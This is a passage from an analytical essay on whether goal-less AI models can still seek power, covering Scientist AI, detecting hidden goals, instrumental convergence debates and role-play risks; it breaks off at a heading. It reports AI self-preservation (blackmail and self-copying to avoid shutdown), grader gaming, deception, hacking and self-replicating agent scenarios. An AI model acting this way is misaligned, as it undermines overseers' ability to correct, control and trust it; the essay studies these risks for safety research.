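In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which is meant to avoid these problems by training a model to explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, but not to act. An ordinary text model learns to write what people write, whereas a Scientist AI would learn to explain why they wrote it. For example, an ordinary model can imitate an enthusiastic product review, but a Scientist AI would estimate how likely it is that the product is good or that the seller paid for the review.

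The system has two parts, one that generates theories to account for the data and one that answers questions. Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, an earlier blog post, outlines how to train them. The first network learns to produce theories in proportion to P(theory | data), the probability that a theory is true given the data. A theory gets a higher probability if it fits the data well and if it is simple. The second network learns only from the first, and it answers a question by averaging over the theories:

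P(answer | question, data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Nobody could compute this sum exactly because there are too many theories, so Bengio plans to train large neural networks to approximate it. He argues that as the networks grow and train for longer, their answers will converge on the correct probabilities.

The averaging is especially useful for checking other AI systems. The Scientist AI would use a harm threshold like the one in LawZero's guardrail, but apply it to the actions that an agent proposes. Suppose one theory has a probability of 95 per cent and implies a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 5 per cent and implies a 40 per cent chance. The average is about 2.1 per cent, so a limit of 1 per cent would stop the action. A model that relied only on the more probable theory would allow it, and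 Bengio thinks current training methods can produce such models. The Scientist AI would also assess each action in its real context, so testers would not need to have foreseen the situation.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest that scientists could use the system to develop theories and design experiments, and that AI researchers could use it to help build more capable systems safely.

They give several reasons for expecting it to have no hidden goals. The training objective does not depend on interaction with the real world, so the system never scores better because of something its answer caused. The objective also has a single best solution, the set of correct probabilities. A hidden goal that affected the answers would move them away from that solution, and more training should bring them back. The design has no persistent memory in which a plan could build up from one question to the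 next. Finally, the preference for simple theories should favour honest ones, presumably because a hidden agenda makes a theory more complicated.

The proposal addresses some of the worries from 2023 better than others. A Scientist AI could treat a hostile author as one possible explanation of a document and estimate that explanation's probability, so it would not need to continue the document in the author's voice. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, Bengio and colleagues would ask the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or affects nothing else. They might also use a second copy of the system to withhold answers that would influence events improperly, such as an election forecast that could change the result.

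Asking about an imagined world is close to the remedy that Hubinger and colleagues doubted. Their objection about strange worlds is probably weaker here, because a system that reasons about causes can assume its own absence without looking for an explanation. Their objection that other AI systems might guess the system's answers still applies.

The weakest step is going from the ideal solution to a network that someone could train. A real network has limited size and training, so it will only approximate the correct probabilities. Its errors may be largest for unusual actions in unfamiliar circumstances, which are the cases where a safety check matters most. Someone could also use the question-answering network to direct an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal. In his earlier post, Bengio calls this network the "AI Agent" and describes the theory-making network as the safest kind of AI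 because it has no goal and does not plan.

In their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add a safety argument about hidden goals, but it still concerns only a design. A better test would be to train such a system and see whether it can match the leading agents at scientific work. Companies have strong commercial reasons to keep building agents instead.

### Showing that a goal is absent

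Good behaviour alone would not prove a developer's claim that a model has no final goals. The model in Meinke's example writes honest code because it predicts that the grader would catch a trick, and it would pass the same tests as a model that writes honest code without taking the grader into account.

Testing can put an upper bound on how often a model shows a behaviour, but the bound is fairly weak. A tester who sees no sign of a goal in 3,000 independent runs can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An agent run a million times a day could still show the behaviour in nearly a thousand of those runs.

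Even that limit assumes the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that were told of a conflict between the grader and someone else, recognised it as a test, and sided with the users or OpenAI's leadership for that reason. This is partly why they planted beliefs through training rather than putting them in the prompt. They are unsure whether the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice the planted beliefs and hide its preferences.

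A tester can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two stages of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent, so a tester who read only the reasoning would have missed some of these runs. Looking inside the network may help catch them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, which found internal signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never brought it up.

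An inspector who finds that a model is especially interested in its grader learns something definite about its goals, but a model without that interest might still have a different goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a family of related goals plausible.

Researchers can test an auditor by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate models whose instructions contained planted behaviours. It scored 72.7 on their measure of audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Auditors trained with simpler scoring schemes learned to manufacture alarming findings, and the researchers had to include models without planted behaviours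 to keep false alarms rare.

Finding an instruction in a prompt is probably easier than finding a goal that formed during training. Rosu and Wang's auditor carried over to harder cases in which fine-tuning had planted the behaviour, but they also cite AuditBench, a benchmark on which auditing systems in practical use largely failed against models hardened to resist them. How much we can learn from a clean audit therefore depends on how well the auditor has done at finding goals that were just as well hidden.

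Convincing evidence that a model has no goals would probably start with a full record of its training, showing that nobody rewarded it for the results of its actions. It would also need tests with a known success rate at finding well-hidden goals, and an understanding of the network good enough to rule out goals that nobody had thought to look for. A base model could meet the training requirement, but the leading agents can't, because developers reward them for results. No published method appears to provide the necessary understanding of any powerful model.

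A developer would also have to repeat much of the work after each new round of training. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that evaluations cannot show what the next generation of models will do, and that the organisation now prioritises studying how training produces such behaviour.

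## Why goals are expected to lead to power-seeking, and what their absence removes

If nobody can yet show that a powerful model has no goals, it matters what a stray goal would lead it to do. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, a few means, such as resources and survival, help with almost any final goal, so many different agents would seek them. A model with a harmless goal could therefore still do harm. An AI that wants to count grains of sand, for example, would have a reason to seek power even if nobody designed it to.

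### The argument and its premises

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) first made this case in *The Basic AI Drives*, which describes tendencies that he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI system "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he uses the example of a chess-playing robot. He assumes only that the robot has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. The robot then has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play chess while unplugged. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, whoever that hurts, because this would help it play better. It has a reason to guard its goal as well, because it would stop pursuing chess if given a different one. Omohundro also expects the robot to break into other machines and copy itself, and he compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with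 playing chess". If he is right, the goal of playing chess is enough to lead to self-replication, hacking and power-seeking.

The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. It can be broken down into four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal and chooses actions for their effect on that goal.
2. Certain means would improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
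3. The agent is intelligent enough to recognise this.
4. No cost or risk, and nothing else the agent values, outweighs the benefit.

Conclusion: the agent will probably pursue those means.

Bostrom states the second premise outright. His list of means includes survival, keeping the same final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He treats the fourth premise as a set of qualifications. For example, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one whose rivals already hold all the resources may gain nothing by trying to expand. His argument about survival assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. He adds that software need not keep one particular machine running to survive, because an exact copy can pursue the same goal. Self-replication would therefore be an easy way for it to survive.

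### Four outcomes and a random goal

The reasoning works even if an observer has no idea what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D, and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. One action keeps only A reachable. The other gives up A but keeps B, C and D reachable, and lets the agent choose among them later. An agent that prefers A takes the first action, and an agent with any other favourite takes the second:

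P(second action) = P(favourite is B, C or D) = ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = ¾

So an agent with a randomly drawn goal takes the second action three times out of four. It doesn't have to enjoy having options or influence, because it takes that action only to reach its favourite outcome. If A is the outcome in which someone switches the agent off, three out of four goals give the agent a reason to avoid A.

A predictor has no favourite among the four, so the calculation can't start. Nothing in this argument favours either action.

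*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a general version of the argument. Tarsney represents a goal as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and draws the function at random without favouring any outcome in advance. He excludes functions that give every outcome the same number, because a system with such a function has "in effect, no final goals". He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes. He proves that if one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with a randomly drawn goal is more likely to choose the larger position. If the larger position extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

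### Where the prediction runs out

Few real choices are like that, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. For example, the agent might face the same four outcomes but choose between two new actions. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of ⅓ each. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to ½, leaving the others with ⅙ each. The table shows how well each action would serve two kinds of agent, where 1 is the best possible result.

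| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes one outcome and is content with any other | 1 | ⅚ |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | ⅓ | ½ |

The easily pleased agent prefers the first action, and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. Each action gives the agent a kind of power, and an observer who doesn't know how easily the agent is pleased can't predict which it will choose. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will do.

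He expects the thesis to be more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt nearly any agent unless its prospects were already excellent or the drawbacks of seeking power were very large. If future AI systems instead have many rivals of similar strength, as powerful people do now, seeking power will be risky and the thesis may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

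Power in this sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't defer to each other are more likely to gain power by taking it from someone.

He does not claim that real AI systems have random goals, and they almost certainly don't. Training is much more likely to produce reward-seeking than sand-counting. How much power a reward-seeker would want probably depends on the details of its goal. A model that cares about all its future scores could use several data centres, but one that cares only about its score on the current attempt has little use for any.

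### From what would help to what an agent will do

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He gives the example that money would help most people with most of their goals, yet most people don't rob banks. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In his view, arguments for catastrophe need the third and strongest claim, and the leading arguments don't establish it.

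One of those arguments is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It is based on counting the outcomes each action leaves open, much as in the four-outcome example, and shows that most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open over shutting down. Thorstad replies with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose nine such states replace outcome A. There are now twelve outcomes, and an agent whose favourite is drawn at random chooses Dreamland three times in four. Either developers can easily make agents harmless by adding such states, or the result is absurd, because one way of counting sheep is much like another, and counting outcomes is not a good guide to how agents behave.

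He also doubts that training picks an agent's values at random. A man who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the number of harmful things he could have done doesn't make him any more likely to do one of them.

Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, another sceptical paper, also studies agents with randomly selected desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some means are convergent but doubts that power-seeking is one of them. Thorstad reports one of Gallow's reasons: disempowering people could close off an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

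These objections are good arguments against a confident prediction of catastrophe, but weaker arguments that a model needs no restrictions. An agent can do serious damage without disempowering humanity, and breaking into one company's servers requires only a modest interest in power. Thorstad himself grants that most of us pursue money and other forms of power some of the time.

The bank example also depends on scruples, which an AI system gets from training. If training stops a capable agent from stealing a password, the agent has a behavioural restriction and needs it. Thorstad offers some evidence that language models have scruples. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cancer cure sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently during a task. For instance, the late o3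 model could keep a promise but usually broke it if it believed its grader rewarded finishing the job.

Tarsney considers agents that are intrinsically averse to seeking power. The possibility of such an aversion makes the prediction that agents will seek power less certain. But an observer who knows nothing about an agent's values has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so on balance they should still expect a tendency towards power. Developers do know something about their models' values, so the disagreement is about how much they know and how reliable their training is.

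Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this directly in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, giving the same 76 prompts to 16 successive versions of a small Olmo 3 model. The prompts concerned behaviours such as evading shutdown, hacking and running copies of the model, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed reasoning of that kind. The share of answers that did rose from 25.0 per cent before reinforcement learning to 46.1 per cent early in the process, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end.

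This is evidence against the expectation that more reinforcement learning always increases power-seeking. It is weak evidence about agents, because the model only wrote answers and had nothing to hack. The peak is also doubtful, because a second judging model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at that point. The training also rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, where extra power would presumably help little.

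### Reasons an AI might have not to improve itself

Greater intelligence is on nearly every list of convergent means, but the law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI would often have good reason to avoid improving itself. He accepts instrumental convergence and applies it to the AI's own position. People have reason to fear a more capable AI with different goals, and an AI considering building a better version of itself has the same reason to fear the result.

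Giving the successor the same training objective would not solve the problem. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal because that is how it earned rewards. It then trains a stronger system on the same objective. The new system finds that casting clips is faster, and comes to value casting instead. The first AI now has a rival for the metal, and that rival might destroy it.

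Salib thinks an AI will probably be able to recognise this danger before it can improve itself, and to improve itself before it can make a successor share its goals. He expects this order because almost anyone can understand the danger, only a few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems could decide.

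Copying itself may carry a similar risk for an AI. If the AI's goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", an exact copy is a competitor. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. But if the goal is about the world, such as having more bent metal, the copy is an ally, and Bostrom's point about duplicates applies.

Omohundro had already noticed part of the problem. He expected AI systems to think hard before changing themselves, because a small change to their goals could spoil everything they did afterwards, but he still expected them to go ahead. An AI could also choose a safer improvement, such as running on faster hardware. Salib grants that this would be relatively low-risk, though he suspects that even this could change the AI's priorities.

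The argument is less reassuring about restrictions than its title suggests. It covers only self-improvement, and Salib says an AI might still hack or deceive people for its own ends. The argument also applies only to a system with goals to protect. A model without goals has nothing to lose to a successor, so it would have no reason of this kind to refuse if someone told it to help build one. Salib mentions such tool-like systems in a footnote and calls their use to improve AI a serious danger.

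### Hinton's survival subgoal

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told an audience at the Royal Institution about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers were going to replace it. He concluded that it really didn't want to be shut down. An April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, compares his account with transcripts from Apollo Research. The researchers had told the chatbot that its goal was to advance renewable energy in the long term and that nothing else mattered. They also gave it a made-up company email with the news that the company was abandoning that goal and details of how the chatbot might copy itself.

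When asked about this, Hinton said he had relied on Anthropic's published report on Claude 4. He then argued more generally that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise that "it needs to survive in order to achieve the goals we gave it". So nobody has to give it the goal of surviving.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that this is a very old argument and that people don't behave this way. Someone who agrees to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objects that survival can't be a subgoal. His reasoning resembles Heylighen's: only a system that has to keep itself going, as a living cell does, cares about surviving, and such a system puts survival before everything else.

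The transcripts undermine the story as evidence of a survival instinct, but they fit Hinton's general argument fairly well. The researchers gave the chatbot a goal, and it copied itself to achieve that goal. They also made the argument's fourth premise true by telling the chatbot that nothing else mattered. Mitchell's example of a person fetching coffee shows what happens without such an instruction, since the person has many other concerns. Thorstad makes much the same reply.

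Di Paolo's objection is about caring, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on it. A chess player defends the queen without valuing it for its own sake, and will give it up if that wins the game. Mitchell also accepts that even AI systems that are only playing a role could have catastrophic effects if people gave them access to things like bank accounts.

### Whether a short task is enough

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, argued in Scientific American that even a brief task can give a robot an incentive to disable its off switch. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for example, will fail if someone switches it off on the way.

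Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could then use extra resources to keep checking the count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources. Crawford (2023), an essayist who reviewed the evidence for power-seeking at the time and found little, replies that a system would behave like this only under extreme pressure to optimise. Companies have no reason to build such a system, because endlessly checking the same paperclips would be a very bad investment.

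Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish an hour-long task. If it leaves its off switch alone, it has a 99.99 per cent chance of finishing. If it tampers with the switch, there is a 1 per cent chance that an alarm ends the task. Tampering would lower its chance of finishing to about 99 per cent, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone. Now suppose it learns that an administrator has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. Tampering would then raise its chance of finishing from about 50 to 99 per cent. The task is no longer than before, but the likely interruption gives the agent a reason to tamper.

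The same goes for access. If the agent can't finish its task without a locked file, breaking in might raise its chance of success from zero to 60 per cent. A short task gives an agent little reason to gather power in general, but can give it a strong reason to gain the specific power the task requires. OpenAI's agents were working on assigned tests when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

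An agent would usually waste time by copying itself, but copying becomes more useful as tasks get longer. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that something permanently interrupts the agent, a one-day task is fairly safe, but a 100-day task has about a 63 per cent chance of being cut short. A spare copy on another computer would then be worth some effort.

*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, argues that a program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it was built to search, so it makes no sense to expect a chess program to pursue its goal by steps outside the game. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but the post also raises the case of programs with a wider search space. An agent that can write and run code has a very wide one, which includes almost anything a person could do at the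 same keyboard with the same permissions.

### What the absence of goals removes

If a model has neither final goals nor task goals, instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect it to seek power. It is not trying to achieve anything that being switched off would prevent or a second copy would help with. Omohundro warned that an intelligent system with a goal would treat barriers as "problems to solve". Having no goals removes this reason for a model to work against its own sandbox. A model with task goals but no final goals gets only part of this benefit, since it may still have a reason to get past whatever is blocking its current task.

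The absence of goals does not show that a model is harmless. The argument that a model without goals poses little danger works only if goals are the only thing that can produce self-replication, hacking and power-seeking. In their work on instrumental convergence, Omohundro and Bostrom give reasons to think that goals lead to such behaviour, but no reason to think that only goals do.

The four-outcome example shows how power-seeking could have another source. Suppose someone asks a predictor what an agent with an unknown goal would do. The accurate answer gives the second action, which preserves power, a probability of three in four. If the surrounding software then picks an action according to those probabilities and carries it out, the system will take the power-preserving action as often as the agent would, even though the predictor has no preference among the outcomes.

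## How a model that wants nothing can still propose harmful actions

A model in ordinary use could behave like the predictor in the four-outcome example. People ask models for effective plans, and some very effective plans are dangerous. A model might also write a harmful plan because it is playing a character who would make one.

### The paperclip program

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2022 under the name Veedrac, makes the case with a thought experiment about the text predictor that the confident engineer thought harmless. The model has better intuition than any person, but one pass through the network is equivalent to perhaps ten seconds of human thought, and the model has no information about the date or who is using it.

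The model's owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names two online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, the model answers with a program a few lines long. The program would ask the model for a list of ways to get paperclips, ask it for code to carry out each one, and run that code without anyone checking it. Every query would begin with a note that the answer is part of a program to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, and that the program can query the model again.

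None of this requires a hidden motive. The model only needs the information that language models can write simple programs and that trying many ideas at once is a good way to get paperclips. The program contains a mistake because the model has no information about which command would start it on this computer, so it makes up a plausible one.

The owner reads the program, decides not to run it and goes back to the shops. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the owner had run it. The code might have crashed, or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, the output from one run of the model notes that the program's many pieces are badly coordinated and suggests improvements. The program builds new versions of itself, spreads through the local computer cluster and starts recording its results. The best-organised branch then shuts the others down. By the end, a large system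 is improving itself to get paperclips, but the network inside it has not changed.

### A good answer at every step

The table follows the worst case and separates what the model contributes from what makes it happen.

| Step | Question the model answers well | What turns the answer into action |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for a better way | Which method would get the most paperclips? | The owner runs the program |
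| The program collects ideas | What could someone try? | The program passes each idea on |
| The program requests code | What code would carry out this idea? | The program runs the code |
| One run suggests improvements | What is holding this program back? | The program runs a revised version |
| One branch stops the others | Which jobs are wasting computing power? | The branch has permission to stop them |

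The model in Veedrac's story doesn't need to care about paperclips or whether anyone runs its code. Eli Tyre, a reader, couldn't see how one branch could stop the others. Veedrac replied that they all run with the same permissions, and that it is sensible for a program to look for redundant jobs. So the most aggressive act in the story, one branch stopping the others, is routine cleanup by a program with too much access.

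Veedrac concluded that the danger comes from optimality, meaning how close an answer is to the best possible one. A good enough plan can be very dangerous even though it has no goals, while a dog is an agent with goals and isn't very dangerous. Tyre objected that most highly optimised outputs are harmless, such as the length of a piece of wood measured to the nearest atom, which is only a number on paper. Veedrac answered that the number is safe because a number leaves so little room for anything else, but that the shortest program to carry out the measurement might not be safe. If that is right, developers can remove a good deal of danger by limiting the form of the answer, because a model that can only return a number has far fewer ways to do damage than one that can return a program.

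The argument depends on the model giving the best answer it can find. A base model gives a likely answer, and the likely answer to a question about paperclips is the name of a shop. Developers get better answers largely by rewarding models for results, but this kind of training also builds task goals. The story therefore applies least well to the models that most clearly want nothing. A prompt can improve a base model's answers somewhat by presenting the text as an expert's work, as the owner in the story does by introducing the model as smart and helpful.

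### How much depends on running the program

In the story's actual ending, the program does no harm because the owner never runs it. Veedrac accepts that this counts in favour of models that aren't agents. An agent that wanted its code run would have kept trying to persuade the owner until it succeeded, but this model moves on to the next question. So far, nearly all of the danger comes from running the program, and one careful person was enough to prevent that.

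It would be unwise to count on everyone being that careful. Another reader, Kronopath, pointed to a hobbyist's tool for controlling a computer in plain English through GPT-3, and predicted that someone would run a program like the one in the story if it existed. Veedrac agreed that code from GPT-3 was no threat to humanity, but thought "don't run code from neural networks" was the wrong lesson. Text can affect the world in other ways too, though code is the quickest and most precise.

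The essay gives the example of an owner who refuses all code from the model and wants only advice on building a paperclip factory. The model helps to invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which the owner controls, but sending it the wrong instructions would kill everyone. The owner then gives up nanotechnology too and asks only for help with existing technology, so computers improve and somebody else builds a dangerous AI. This last example is weak, because by the same reasoning anyone who has ever improved a computer would share the blame. The factory is a better example because a person carries out the model's advice and no code from the model ever runs.

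Programs that query a model repeatedly are now common. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) had GPT-5 write code that called a smaller model on pieces of a long text. On a test that required comparing pairs of entries throughout the text, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone and 58 with these calls. When calls could lead to further calls, up to three levels deep, it scored 76. The code kept the intermediate results, so the limits of a single run mattered much less. This undermines one of the confident engineer's reasons for thinking the model harmless, that it can't plan beyond one pass without a memory.

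The experiment differs from the story in important ways. Zhang and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to work like this, whereas the model in the story suggests it unprompted. They also capped the number of levels, and their tasks were questions about documents and code, so GPT-5 had nothing to acquire.

### Whether the goal comes in with the question

The owner asks for paperclips, and the program repeats that goal in every query. The essay concedes that even the first short program was an agent, with a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. The story therefore shows that the goal can be in the text rather than in the network, not that power-seeking can arise without any goal.

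A reader called DPiepgrass asked why a model with no conception of itself would start reasoning about its role in a larger agent. Veedrac answered that the note at the top of each query could describe that role. The model only has to continue the note sensibly, which doesn't require believing it. If the note describes a badly coordinated program, a sensible continuation is a proposal for coordinating the program better.

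This is a problem for the four-step argument, because its first premise is about goals in general and its second is about goals in the model, while here the goal belongs to the system built around the model. A defender could reply that the third premise already covers the case as an accident, since the owner wanted paperclips and nothing more. That is fair, but it makes the fourth premise much harder to satisfy, because this system would look for a way around a barrier that stopped it, unlike a system that was about to delete the wrong folder by mistake.

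Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained that the piece reads more like a story than an argument. This seems right about the later steps, which need a long run of good answers. Suppose the worst case takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. A single branch then succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. Veedrac would presumably reply that only one branch has to survive, and that with 50 independent branches, the chance of at least one succeeding is over 99 per cent. But the branches aren't independent, because they all come from the same network. A mistake that ruins one will often ruin the rest, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

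### When the best plan uses the AI itself

In *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion without using a program. He imagines a tool AI, which only recommends plans. Someone asks it for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which is intelligent and perhaps able to improve itself. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and that the smarter the AI is, the better this plan becomes.

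An AI tool can propose putting itself in charge without wanting anything. Suppose its job is to list plans by their chance of success, and it estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance if a team of people runs it and an 80 per cent chance if the AI does. The version with the AI in charge then goes to the top of the list. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, applied to the plans a system ranks rather than to the system's own goals. The plan also needn't mention agents. According to Armstrong, it could be a complicated scheme that makes the AI an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the AI often and always do what it recommends.

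Several commenters thought that ordinary software refutes this. Google Maps, for example, gives people directions to the place they asked for and doesn't propose taking over the car. The best reply in the discussion was that Google's engineers had narrowed the search by hand to routes that an ordinary car can drive. A general planner is useful because nobody has narrowed its search like that, and narrowing it safely is the hard part.

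Another commenter suggested telling the tool to do a limited task and then stop. A tool told to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't turn itself into an agent that kept making them. But "suggest a plan and stop" limits only what the tool does, not the effects of the plan after the tool has stopped.

In one exchange, a commenter expected a single-minded AI to be blunt because it would have no reason to disguise its plan. The reply compared two plans that both give the AI resources, one described accurately and the other described as a way to give everyone "a hug and a pony". Someone would object to the accurately described plan and people would stop it halfway, but nobody would object to the misleading one until it was too late. A tool that ranks plans by their chance of success will therefore recommend the misleading one, deceiving people without intending to.

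This depends on how the designers define success. The disguise helps only because the ranking treats people's objections as an obstacle like any other. If the tool had to estimate each plan's chances on the assumption that everyone affected fully understood it, a false description would not raise that estimate. This safeguard is easy to describe, but designers would still need a way to check that the tool really made that assumption.

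Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models recommend themselves for power, but some indirect evidence suggests that they favour AI as an answer. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five ranked suggestions on investments, courses of study, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about study or start-ups but in only 41 per cent of those about investments.

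Recommending a degree in AI is very different from recommending that an AI run the company, and it may be good advice in the 2020s. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of a bias toward AI. The researchers gave the models details of real jobs and changed only the job title, from an ordinary one to a similar one related to AI. The models' salary estimates rose by about 10 per cent, but actual salaries for the AI jobs were less than 3 per cent higher. A planner with the same bias might rank an AI-run plan first even when it wasn't the best, so Armstrong's conclusion could hold in some cases where his reason for it does not.

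### Playing a character who seeks power

A model can also propose something harmful because it fits the text the model is writing. *Agentic GPT simulations*, a brief and openly speculative forum post, considers a model that has no goals but is portraying a character who does. If a prompt let the character work out that a text model was producing it, and the model had access to other software, the post predicts that the character would copy the model to other computers and seek power, and that it could destroy the world as a result.

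A model that wants nothing can cause harm by writing as an ambitious villain, but only under certain conditions. The text so far has to make such a character likely. The model has to portray the character's skill as well as its ambition, because a hacking method that works only in fiction will fail on a real computer. The character also has to last through a long task, and a base model drops its villain as soon as the text changes subject. Finally, a program has to act on the character's words, or a person has to believe them.

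Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character trying to survive would also need some idea of what it was trying to save. This might be the computers in a particular data centre, every running copy of the chatbot, or just the copy in the current conversation. Each would lead to different behaviour, so a developer who guards against one may miss the others.

There is good evidence that models pick up such characters from what they read. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small base models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. One action was always something that would tempt an AI with bad intentions, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The table shows how often each model chose that action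 in two sets of questions. The researchers wrote extra training documents about situations like those in the first set, but not the second.

| Text used in training | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

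These models had only predictive training, so nobody had rewarded them for gaining anything. They chose the tempting action when it seemed to be what an AI would do. A model guessing between two options would score 50 per cent, which makes the high figures less alarming. The fall to 9 and 6 per cent is more impressive. Tice and colleagues found that much of the benefit remained after they trained the models further as chatbots.

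Larger commercial models show signs of the same thing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Anthropic's follow-up describes other failures in simulated workplaces, such as agents altering records and hiding a change to some code.

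In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general account of such results. Like the role-play view, their account treats a chatbot as a character, which they call the Assistant. They started Claude Opus 4's reply with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model finished the sentence by writing that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded that goal, but it is the goal of a dangerous AI in the stories people tell about AI, including Veedrac's.

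On one reading of this account, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, while on the opposite reading it is an alien agent wearing the character as a mask. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. In one experiment, they wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it strongly dislikes, stopped just before the result, and had the model continue the user's message. In one version, the model gave the liked task's side of the coin an 88 per cent chance and the other side 1 per cent. The base model it came from gave each side about 50 per cent. So after further training, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the user was supposed to be writing. The claim that only the characters want things, and the network does not, is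 therefore safer to make about a base model than about a finished product.

A model may propose harmful actions even if the character it portrays has good intentions. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that a model portrays a whole story and not just the Assistant, and some stories about helpful people end with their corruption. The Assistant could then propose something harmful because the story had reached that point, without having planned it.

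### Harm that needs only a reader

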